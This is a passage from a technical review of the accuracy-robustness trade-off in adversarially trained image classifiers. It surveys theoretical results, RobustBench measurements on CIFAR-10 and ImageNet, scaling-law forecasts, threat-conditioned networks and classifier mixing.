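$$\frac{p^2}{1-p}(1-u)+p(1-v)\le\frac{p\,\delta}{1-p}$$

Since p is at least one half, p²/(1−p) is at least 1 − p, so the left side is at least as large as the bound on robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is therefore at most pδ/(1−p).

For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, this limit is 0.95 × 0.01/0.05, or 19%. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 76%, and each further point of clean accuracy lowers the limit by another 19 points. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Using it gives up at most five points of clean accuracy, but a classifier that keeps those five points has almost no robustness.

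Tsipras and colleagues also show that a linear support vector machine trained on this distribution to minimize the ordinary loss has more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimizing the adversarial loss instead gives the classifier that relies on x₁ alone. These results assume perfect knowledge of the distribution, so more data would not change them.

They do depend on the size of the perturbation. If η were 6/√d and the adversary could move each feature by only η/2, the mean of the weak features' average would still be three standard deviations on the correct side of the decision boundary. A classifier using this average would then have 99.87% robust accuracy and even higher clean accuracy.

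### Natural error and boundary error

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), the starting point is an identity that holds for every classifier:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is one minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an adversary can push across its decision boundary without exceeding the perturbation limit. In the ResNet-18 results of Robey and colleagues, adversarial training raised natural error by 10 points and lowered boundary error, as measured by their attack, by about 56 points.

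The identity by itself does not imply a trade-off, because it allows both terms to be zero. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a trade-off in which inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the label alternates between stripes of width ε. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes and has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% natural error and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%.

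Their main theorems concern a loss function that a network can minimize. With f(x) for the score whose sign is the label, φ for a standard smooth loss, and λ for a weight, the method called TRADES minimizes

$$\mathbb E\Big[\varphi\big(f(x)\,y\big)+\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Zhang and colleagues bound the gap between a classifier's robust error and the lowest possible natural error using two terms. The first penalizes wrong answers, and the second penalizes scores that change sign near the input. They call the bound tight because its two sides are almost equal for some distribution and some classifier. This describes how good the bound is in the worst case, and does not establish a minimum loss of accuracy for photographs.

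### Sensitivity and smoothness

Two other papers claim more general trade-offs. *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) considers a single numerical observation that comes from one of two known distributions. A classifier here is a set of boundary points on the number line. They define its sensitivity as the largest rate at which its accuracy changes when an adversary alters any one parameter of the distributions, such as a mean.

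When decision boundaries are placed to maximize accuracy, shifting one slightly has no first-order effect on accuracy, but under certain assumptions it has a first-order effect on sensitivity. Some small shift therefore makes the classifier less sensitive and usually slightly less accurate. In an example with two Gaussians, moving the boundaries reduced accuracy from 78.9% to 77.7% and sensitivity by 40%. When an adversary raised the standard deviation of one class from 4 to 7, the less sensitive classifier was more accurate, at 69.5% compared with 68.6%.

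The theorem assumes that one parameter has a strictly larger effect on accuracy than all the others, and that changing it would move the best boundary. The first assumption fails for two equally common Gaussians with the same standard deviation, because the best boundary lies halfway between them and both means affect accuracy equally. Moving the boundary towards either mean makes the classifier more sensitive to that mean, so the most accurate classifier is also less sensitive than those with nearby boundaries. The paper's claim that accuracy inevitably increases sensitivity is therefore too strong. Al Makdah and colleagues themselves find that moving the two distributions further apart increases accuracy and reduces sensitivity. Their adversary shifts a whole distribution, whereas the usual one chooses a perturbation for each input.

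The second result, from Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, covers a wide range of models and uses the usual adversary. Let L(f) be the average, over inputs, of the squared largest change that an allowed perturbation makes to the prediction. For squared loss, and for a common loss on class probabilities,

$$\text{clean loss}+\text{adversarial loss}\ \ge\ \tfrac16\max\{L(f),\ \text{label noise}\}$$

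where the label noise is the average squared difference between two independent labels for the same input. The idea is simple. If the predictions for x and for its perturbed version differ a lot, they can't both be close to the same y.

Robustness therefore requires giving up some accuracy if every nearly optimal predictor changes sharply under small perturbations. The theorem does not establish whether real data meet this condition. If an accurate and smooth predictor exists, the bound allows both losses to be small. For plain error rates, the sharpness part of the bound adds little to the earlier identity, which already implies that robust error is at least the share of inputs within ε of the decision boundary.

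The result is more informative for regression. In linear regression with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, Bahmani finds that robustness substantially reduces accuracy once the ℓ2 limit is well above the ratio of noise to signal. If the noise is a tenth as large as the signal, this happens at a limit of around 0.1. The ℓ∞ threshold may be smaller by a factor of √d, where d is the number of inputs. For 3,072 inputs with weights of equal size and the same noise-to-signal ratio, it is around 0.002. These thresholds omit constant factors and, like the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, assume unlimited data.

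### Distances between classes in image datasets

The main case against an unavoidable trade-off rests on a measurement by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020). In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, they computed the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class, using datasets that included SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some ImageNet classes grouped into broad animal categories).

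| Dataset | Perturbation limit (ε) | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Half the training distance, divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

They left out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, including three of the 73,257 images in SVHN. The MNIST limit is lower than the 0.3 that many papers use. At 0.3, the MNIST value in the last column would be 1.2.

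If all members of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and robust to every perturbation smaller than r. Such a perturbation leaves an input less than r from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every other class. Yang and colleagues argue that real image classes are separated, whereas the classes in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues overlap. They conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification.

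A gap between differently labeled inputs in a finite sample can't establish that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on the whole distribution. If someone drew 50,000 inputs from the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, with d = 3,072, the closest pair with different labels would be about 3.8 apart, 35 times the adversary's limit of 0.108. The sample would pass the separation test, even though no such classifier exists for that distribution. The gap is this large because two independent inputs with thousands of features almost always differ a lot in at least one feature, whatever their labels.

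Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured actual images, and that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. They still expect high accuracy and robustness on these test sets. The nearest-member classifier achieves both if it is given the members of every class, including the test images. A trained classifier has to predict the test labels from other images, and the distances alone don't guarantee that it can.

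Human vision is better evidence that a robust classifier exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that people recognize objects accurately and are unaffected by small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues observe that people are less accurate than trained models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. Both observations can be true, and together they suggest that robustness reduces accuracy in principle, but not by much.

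### How much more data robustness needs

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, the training data may not be enough to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for two d-dimensional Gaussian classes centred at θ and −θ. θ has length √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ proportional to the fourth root of d.

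The learner in their model reverses the sign of the training examples labeled −1, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. With one example, most of each weight is noise. The resulting errors mostly cancel on clean inputs, so they hardly matter there, but an adversary can exploit every weight, including the useless ones. Averaging more examples reduces the noise.

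The following estimates are for d = 3,072, σ² = 20, every coordinate of θ equal to 1 or −1, and an adversary that can change each feature by up to 0.5.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 72% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Schmidt and colleagues study a data model in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes ten or twenty. They prove that for any learning algorithm, the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to ε²√d, up to a logarithmic factor, where ε is the perturbation size and d is the input dimension. Moving from CIFAR-10 images to 224-by-224 colour images would multiply the requirement by seven. With enough data, though, the same classifier is both accurate and robust.

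The extra data requirement also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is either +1 or −1, much as most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white. Linear classifiers again need far more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs no more data than ordinary learning. This may be why robustness is much easier to achieve on MNIST.

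On CIFAR-10, adversarial training shows clear signs of having too little data. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that classified almost all training images correctly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%. Its clean accuracy on test images was about 87%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalize.

Learning a robust classifier can require an impractical amount of data. The "No Free Robustness" theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* uses inputs whose first d − 1 features mark a corner of a hypercube. An arbitrary rule gives each corner a label, and the sign of the last feature always equals that label. A linear classifier can therefore reach 100% accuracy using only the last feature. A fully robust classifier also exists, since the rule gives the label from the other features. But if an adversary can flip the last feature,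 a robust learner has to learn each corner's label separately. With d = 31 there are about a billion corners, so a million training examples cover fewer than one in a thousand, and the learner can only guess the labels of the rest.

### Why robust training can raise clean error

Those examples explain low robust accuracy. A shortage of data can also make robust training reduce clean accuracy, even if the perfect predictor is robust. One example is linear regression with three uncorrelated inputs that have mean zero and variances 1, 10 and 1. The true output is x₁ + x₃. An adversary may add any multiple of (1, −1, −1) to the input, which leaves the true output unchanged. The learner has one labelled example, the input (1, 0, 0) with output 1, and chooses the smallest weights that fit the information it is given.

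| Training | Learned predictor | Mean squared error on clean data | Changed by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | x₁ | 1.00 | yes |
| Robust | x₁ + x₂/2 + x₃/2 | 2.75 | no |
| Robust self-training | x₁ + x₂/11 + 10x₃/11 | 0.09 | no |

Robust training has to offset the weight on x₁, which it does by spreading weight over x₂ and x₃. This makes the weights small, but x₂ is irrelevant and varies a lot, so clean error almost triples.

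Robust self-training uses unlabelled data to avoid the problem. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes a method in which a standard model first labels extra inputs, and robust training then uses both the original and the extra examples. In the linear version from *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the learner considers predictors that fit the labelled data and are unaffected by the perturbations, and picks the one whose predictions are closest on average to the standard predictor's. Because x₂ varies a lot in the unlabelled inputs, the learner gives it little weight.

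In this linear setting, the method never has a higher clean error than standard training. The true predictor fits the labels and gives the same output under the perturbations, so moving from the standard predictor to the nearest one with those properties can't take the learner further from the true predictor. The argument holds only when the labels have no noise, the perturbations leave the true output unchanged, and there is enough unlabelled data to know the input distribution.

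Experiments on real images complicate the explanation that robust training loses accuracy for lack of data. Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set and found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it with larger training sets. If lack of data were the only cause, the loss should eventually shrink as the training set grows. They did not see this with the datasets they had.

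### Model size and training methods

A network may also be too small to be robust. A model's smoothness depends on its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which its output can change relative to a change in the input. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that, for a broad class of distributions, a model that fits noisy training labels with error below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(nd/k), where k is the number of parameters, n the number of training examples and d the dimension of the input.

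A smooth fit therefore needs around nd parameters, whereas an ordinary fit needs around n. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, nd is about 154 million. This estimate is rough because the law omits constant factors and images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) also conclude that robust training needs many parameters and a lot of data. Having enough parameters is necessary for robustness but does not guarantee it.

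Yang and colleagues blame training methods for the loss of accuracy. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in their experiments correctly classified 93% of training images under attack but only 44% of test images, so it was large enough to fit the training set robustly. They added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, this raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. Its clean accuracy was still below the 96.7% of an ordinary network with dropout.

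The gap between training and test accuracy under attack shrank much more, from 25.7 to 6.5 points. But most of that change came from a drop of about 15 points in robust accuracy on the training data. On CIFAR-10, dropout also narrowed the gap while robust accuracy on test images fell slightly. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence of a better classifier. The experiments show that the training method affects how much clean accuracy robust classifiers lose, but not that a better method would eliminate the loss.

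Finding a robust classifier may also take too much computation. Yang and colleagues cite an example by Bubeck and others in which an accurate classifier is easy to find, but one that is also robust is much harder to find. More computing power helps in principle, but the amount needed may be impractical.

### Perturbations that change the true label

The definition of robust accuracy assumes that every allowed perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. If a perturbation does change the correct label, a classifier counts as vulnerable for following the change and as robust for ignoring it. In the stripes of Zhang and colleagues, an extreme case, moving an input by ε takes it into a stripe with the opposite label, so the classifier counted as vulnerable labels every point correctly.

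Something similar happens in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues. With η = 3/√d, the weak features of a typical attacked input favour the wrong label by about e¹⁸, or 66 million, to one. The strong feature, if it is right, favours the correct label by only 19 to one. An ideal observer who judged the input by the original distribution would therefore put the odds that it belongs to the other class at more than three million to one.

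The regression result also depends on this convention. If the true output is a linear function of the input, changing the input usually changes the true output, but the adversarial loss still compares the prediction with the true output for the original input.

Whether a perturbation changes an image's true label depends on the perturbation's size. Tsipras and colleagues attacked robust networks with much larger perturbations than they had used in training, such as 0.125 in ℓ∞ or 4.7 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and the resulting images often looked like another class. They note that perturbations this large can truly change the class, which would make training against them impossible. The usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about a quarter of 0.125.

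Their list of large perturbations also includes 0.3 in ℓ∞ on MNIST, a common limit for robust training. Florian Tramèr and colleagues reported in 2020 that this kind of problem affects published defences. They made small changes to images that led human labellers to assign a different class, while certifiably robust models provably kept the old label. The distances between dataset images do not rule this out, because an altered image can look like a different digit without being close to any digit in the dataset. The remedy in such cases is a smaller or better-chosen perturbation set.

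### Which costs more resources would remove

| Cause of the cost | Where it appears | Does more data remove it? | Does a larger model or more computation remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed classes overlap | Tsipras and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues; Bahmani | No | No |
| Too few examples | Schmidt and colleagues; *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* | Yes, but the amount may be impossible to collect | No |
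| Model too small for a smooth fit | Bubeck and Sellke | No | Yes |
| Training finds the wrong classifier | Yang and colleagues; *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* | Sometimes, even without labels | Sometimes, but it may need a new method |

These theorems don't show how much each cause contributes to the loss of accuracy on real images. On CIFAR-10, the large gap between training and test accuracy under attack suggests that finite data and training methods matter a lot. Overlap between perturbed classes is harder to assess, because no sample can show how often it occurs in the whole distribution.

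Human performance gives a rough upper limit on the loss of clean accuracy that no amount of resources can remove. If people classify a set of images with accuracy H and no allowed perturbation changes their answers, then a robust classifier with clean accuracy H exists. The unavoidable loss is then at most the best possible clean accuracy minus H. Nobody has tested people against every allowed perturbation, so this limit rests on an assumption.

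## How much accuracy adversarially trained classifiers lose

Theory does not determine how much accuracy a robust image classifier must lose, so the loss has to be measured. The classifiers in this section are adversarially trained and have no certificates, so their robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack.

### How TRADES sets the exchange rate

Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues formulated it uses only attacked images. Apart from the perturbation limit, it has no setting for how much clean accuracy to keep. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues derived from their split of robust error into natural and boundary error, adds one. For more than two labels it minimizes

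$$\mathbb E\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

where f(x) is the network's list of label probabilities and L is the cross-entropy loss. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is large when some allowed perturbation changes the network's output a lot, whether or not that output was correct. It doesn't involve the label y, so training can also use unlabelled images.

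The program searches for the worst x' with about ten gradient steps. It starts from a copy of the image with very slight noise added, because at x itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

The weight 1/λ is an exchange rate between the two terms. Training accepts a rise of up to 1/λ in the clean loss for each unit by which it lowers the second term, and at a weight of zero the method is ordinary training. But a rate between losses doesn't say how many points of accuracy change hands. Zhang and colleagues measured that with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a limit of 0.031 (just under 8/255) and a 20-step PGD attack:

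| Weight (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Robust points gained per clean point lost, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.5 |

As the weight on robustness rises, each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy, so the best weight depends on how often an adversary attacks. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 improves overall accuracy if more than 14% of inputs are adversarial. Raising it from 3 to 5 improves overall accuracy only if more than 68% are.

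On MNIST, with a limit of 0.1, clean accuracy falls by just 0.25 points across the same range of weights, while robust accuracy rises by 4.6 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to MNIST being an easier task.

They also trained a larger CIFAR-10 network, which had a clean accuracy of 95.29% after ordinary training. TRADES lowered this to 88.64% at a weight of 1 and 84.92% at a weight of 6, losses of 6.7 and 10.4 points. The larger loss is close to the 11 points that *PRBench* measured for PGD training on a smaller network.

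### CIFAR-10 since 2017

The loss has since shrunk a lot. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models by their robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. Its top model on 2 April 2026 was a network that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained on 300 million synthetic images. The table compares it with earlier entries and with the ordinary network that RobustBench lists. All are WideResNets, and the two numbers in each name are the depth and the width multiplier.

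| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | |
| Adversarial training, 2017 | 34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 7.6 |
| TRADES, 2019 | 34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 9.9 |
| Extra unlabelled images, 2019 | 28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 5.1 |
| Extra images and a larger network, 2020 | 70-16 | 91.10% | 65.88% | 3.7 |
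| 100 million synthetic images, 2021 | 70-16 | 88.74% | 66.11% | 6.0 |
| 50 million images from better diffusion models, 2023 | 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 1.5 |
| 300 million synthetic images, 2024 | 94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 1.1 |

The 2017 network is more accurate overall than the ordinary one only if an adversary attacks at least 15% of inputs. For the 2024 network, that threshold is 1.5%.

Several things changed between these rows, but RobustBench also has entries that come closer to isolating one of them:

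- *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained a 70-16 network with and without extra images. The extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.20% to 65.88%.
- *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million synthetic images for networks of different sizes. Going from a small ResNet-18 to a 70-16 network added 7.5 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points of clean accuracy.
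- A 28-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.50% with those 100 million images. In 2023, another group reached 92.44% with the same architecture and 20 million images from better diffusion models, and robust accuracy rose from 63.44% to 67.31%. The training recipes may differ in other ways.

On this evidence, more and better images recovered most of the clean accuracy, while larger networks mainly added robustness. This fits the explanation that adversarial training loses accuracy partly because it lacks data. Tsipras and colleagues did not see the loss shrink with larger training sets, but they had far fewer than tens of millions of images.

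### The loss depends on the baseline

The leader's loss of 1.1 points is too large to be chance. Even if the two networks never misclassified the same image, the standard error of the difference would be only 0.34 points. But the ordinary network in the comparison is much smaller. The natural baseline would be an ordinary 94-16 network trained on the same 300 million synthetic images, which would probably be more than 94.78% accurate, but RobustBench doesn't list one.

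The loss is clearly larger when measured against stronger ordinary models. The undefended vision transformer that Carlini and colleagues used for denoised smoothing had a clean accuracy of 97.9%, 4.2 points above the leading adversarially trained classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, which makes the loss about six points.

With a weak baseline, an adversarially trained network can even appear to gain clean accuracy. At the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, Croce and colleagues list a 28-10 network from 2023, adversarially trained with synthetic images, with a clean accuracy of 95.16%, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary network of the same architecture. A developer could truthfully report no loss from this comparison, even though the ordinary network was trained without the synthetic images.

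### ImageNet

The usual ℓ∞ limit on ImageNet is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit. These results come from the same model list, as of 22 May 2026. XCiT-L12 and Swin-L are vision transformers.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, 2019 | ResNet-50 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| Adversarial, 2020 | ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
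| Adversarial, 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| Adversarial, February 2023 | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Adversarial (MIMIR), December 2023 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Only ResNet-50 allows a like-for-like comparison with an ordinary network, and the better of its two robust versions loses 12.5 points of clean accuracy. The two Swin-L networks have higher clean accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50, but Swin-L is a far stronger architecture and the list has no ordinary version of it. The undefended ImageNet classifier of Carlini and colleagues reached 88.6%, ten points above the current leader. The two models differ in more than their training, so ten points is only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

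The order of the top two also means little. RobustBench tests ImageNet models on 5,000 images, so the leader is ahead by six images.

Both robust and clean accuracy depend heavily on the training recipe. Swin-B, a smaller relative of Swin-L, had a robust accuracy of 38.30% in a 2022 paper and 56.16% in a 2023 paper. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 74.66% to 76.16%. A trade-off measured with one recipe can therefore greatly overstate how much clean accuracy a classifier must lose to become robust.

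### A forecast ceiling for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much adversarial training could improve with more data and computation. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings. They measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and is zero for a perfect match. FID ranged from 1.65 for the best setting to 35.5 for the worst.

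With few exceptions, each network trained on each image only once. All the runs used TRADES with a weight of 5, so the relative weight of clean and robust loss was the same throughout.

They then fitted formulas that predict the test loss from the number of parameters N and the number of images D. The main one is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

where B and E also depend on image quality. The constant E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and endless images.

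According to the fit, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good, and the previous record holder was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same amount of training computation, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the record holder, with 267 million, reached 70.69%. A much larger run then reached 73.71%, which is still the highest in the ranking.

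The researchers forecast that even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation, accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, which is also their estimate of human performance. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. Their best model used a little over 10²¹ operations.

The ceiling is best treated as a rough guess. By the paper's own formula for computation, the runs used in the fit span about a thousandfold range, and 10³⁰ operations is about four billion times the largest run. The ceiling also depends on the choice of formula for the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues tried one without the constant E, and for one of their image sets it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations. That is below 0.55 and 0.56, the lowest possible losses under the formulas with a constant. This formula therefore doesn't support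 the others on whether there is a ceiling, although Bartoldson and colleagues say that all their approaches suggest similar conclusions.

The compute forecast is better supported than the predicted ceiling on robust accuracy. It assumes existing methods, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs better algorithms and architectures, not just more scale.

### What people see in the attacked images

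To find out why accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. GPT-4 and three members of the team labelled the attacked versions, and the three people then labelled the originals.

On average, the people got about 64% of the attacked images right. If they were also right on all 7,371 images that the model classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 got 44% of the attacked images right, which would make its accuracy on the whole test set 85.31% under the same assumption.

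The study also asked the raters how confident they were. It counts an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images count as invalid. In 39% of these, the model and most of the raters chose the same wrong label, so the attack had apparently changed the image to show a different object. The rest were mostly too ambiguous to recognize.

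Perturbations of the usual size, 8/255, seem to have changed the true label of about 7% of the test images. Without these invalid images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and estimated human accuracy would be 96.46%.

The human figure comes from only three people, all from the research team, and they also made mistakes on the original images. Bartoldson and colleagues report that performance was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. This implies that people got 11 to 15% of the originals wrong, depending on whether the 25% means percentage points or a relative drop. The attack did not cause those mistakes, which account for three to four of the 9.5 points of human error.

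More importantly, the attack was designed to fool the network. The paper acknowledges that an attack designed to fool people might fool them more often. The 90.46% therefore does not measure human worst-case accuracy, and it may be close to the forecast ceiling only by coincidence.

The corrected score of 79.49% is also hard to compare with other models' scores. It excludes images that this model got wrong and people couldn't recognize, but includes every image that the model got right, so another model's corrected score would exclude different images.

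### Records that did not hold

Two years after the study, RobustBench had no higher confirmed result, though this may partly reflect how often people update the list. As of August 2025, RobustBench's code had last changed on 31 March of that year, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects.

MeanSparse (2024) adds an extra operation to an already trained network. Applied to the leading model, it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent record and 1.6 points above the original. A further evaluation lowered this to 73.10%, 0.6 points below the original. The score of a 2021 defence built on neural differential equations fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%.

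Robust accuracy is only an upper bound, not a guarantee, so a stronger attack can lower any of these figures.

Scores for conventional adversarially trained networks are more likely to hold than scores for models with unusual added components. RobustBench lists eleven conventional networks whose original papers used another attack besides AutoAttack, and none of their scores fell by more than 0.13 points. The large revisions were all to models with unusual components. The leader is a conventional network, so its 73.71% may well be close to the lowest accuracy any practical attack could cause, but nobody has proved that.

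RobustBench also includes a 2020 network with a proven minimum accuracy under attack. Its accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack and the proven minimum is 32.24%, so no future attack can lower it by more than another 0.4 points. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, 50 points below the ordinary network's, partly because it has just five layers.

### One network for many threat levels

A network trained for a perturbation limit of 8/255 loses clean accuracy. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, try to avoid this with a network that takes the limit as a second input. A small module turns the limit into a scale and a shift for each channel of the network's internal features, which adds 4.6% to the parameter count of a ResNet-18.

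During training, the program draws a perturbation limit at random from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, attacks the image within that limit, and gives the network the limit as an input. The developer can favour clean accuracy by having the program draw zero more often.

In the paper's September 2026 results, a WideResNet-28-10 reaches 94.19% clean accuracy and 48.27% robust accuracy at 8/255. Ordinary training in the same setup gives 95.37% clean accuracy, so the loss is 1.2 points. Both the attack and the test procedure make this result look better than it is.

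The attack was PGD with 20 steps, the paper's default. Hou and Liu give no AutoAttack result for this version, but they give one for a nearly identical version trained more often on clean images. The table compares it with networks they trained separately for each limit.

| Training limit | Clean accuracy | PGD at 8/255 | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 95.37% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
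| 1/255 | 94.67% | 14.12% | 7.42% |
| 2/255 | 93.22% | 28.29% | 19.96% |
| 4/255 | 90.91% | 39.79% | 31.49% |
| 8/255 | 86.40% | 45.09% | 37.51% |
| All five, with the limit as an input | 94.56% | 46.63% | 24.47% |

The new network is the most robust under PGD, but under AutoAttack it is 13 points less accurate than the network trained for 8/255. Its accuracy falls by 22 points from PGD to AutoAttack, while that network's falls by less than 8. Gradient masking can produce this pattern, though the paper doesn't test for it.

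Under AutoAttack, Hou and Liu's network does worse than the best separately trained one at limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, for both architectures they tested. They nevertheless write that it matches or beats the best separately trained network at every limit and under every attack.

The other problem is that the network needs the threat level as an input. Its clean accuracy comes from a test with that input set to zero, and its robust accuracy from one with it set to 8/255. A defender rarely knows whether an image has been attacked, let alone by how much. Hou and Liu acknowledge this requirement in their conclusion.

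They also tested a ResNet-18 with the input held fixed, which is closer to what a defender could do. With the input set to zero, the model had a clean accuracy of 93.85% but an accuracy of only 11.68% under PGD at 8/255. With the input set to 8/255, its accuracy was 87.44% on clean images and 25.28% under AutoAttack. A conventional ResNet-18 trained for 4/255 did better on both, with 88.51% on clean images and 26.78% under AutoAttack.

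The paper suggests that a future system could estimate the threat level from the image. An adversary could then attack the estimator as well. If the estimator classified an attacked image as unaltered, the network would switch to its least robust setting.

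## Combining an accurate classifier with a robust one

A network can adjust to the threat level only if that level is known. Using two networks can avoid this requirement. A standard network, trained only for clean accuracy, and a robust one both classify every input, and the system combines their outputs. Ideally, the standard network determines the classification of ordinary inputs and the robust one determines that of altered inputs, without anyone having to identify the altered inputs.

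### A guarantee for mixed probabilities

Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, take a weighted average of the two networks' label probabilities. In this section, g is the standard network, h is the robust one, and w is the weight on h. The mixture gives each label c the probability

$$m_c=(1-w)\,g_c+w\,h_c$$

and returns the label with the highest value. Suppose h labels the original image y. On any altered version, the mixture's lead for y over another label c is

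$$m_y-m_c=(1-w)(g_y-g_c)+w(h_y-h_c)\ \ge\ -(1-w)+w(h_y-h_c)$$

The inequality holds because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so g_y − g_c is never below −1, however the adversary perturbs the input. The mixture therefore returns y throughout the perturbation set if h's lead for y stays above (1 − w)/w there. Averaging raw scores would give no such guarantee, because they have no upper limit.

With w = 0.8, the required lead is 0.25. Suppose an attack makes g assign probability 1 to a wrong label. If h assigns 0.60 to the correct label and 0.30 to that wrong label, the mixture assigns them 0.48 and 0.44 and predicts the correct label. If h assigns them 0.55 and 0.35, the mixture assigns them 0.44 and 0.48 and predicts the wrong label.

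At w = 0.5, the required lead is 1, which h could reach only by being completely certain. At any lower weight, the required lead is more than 1, which is impossible, so the guarantee is useful only if w exceeds 0.5. The guarantee can't be improved without assuming something about g, because whenever h's lead is below the required lead, some g would make the mixture wrong.

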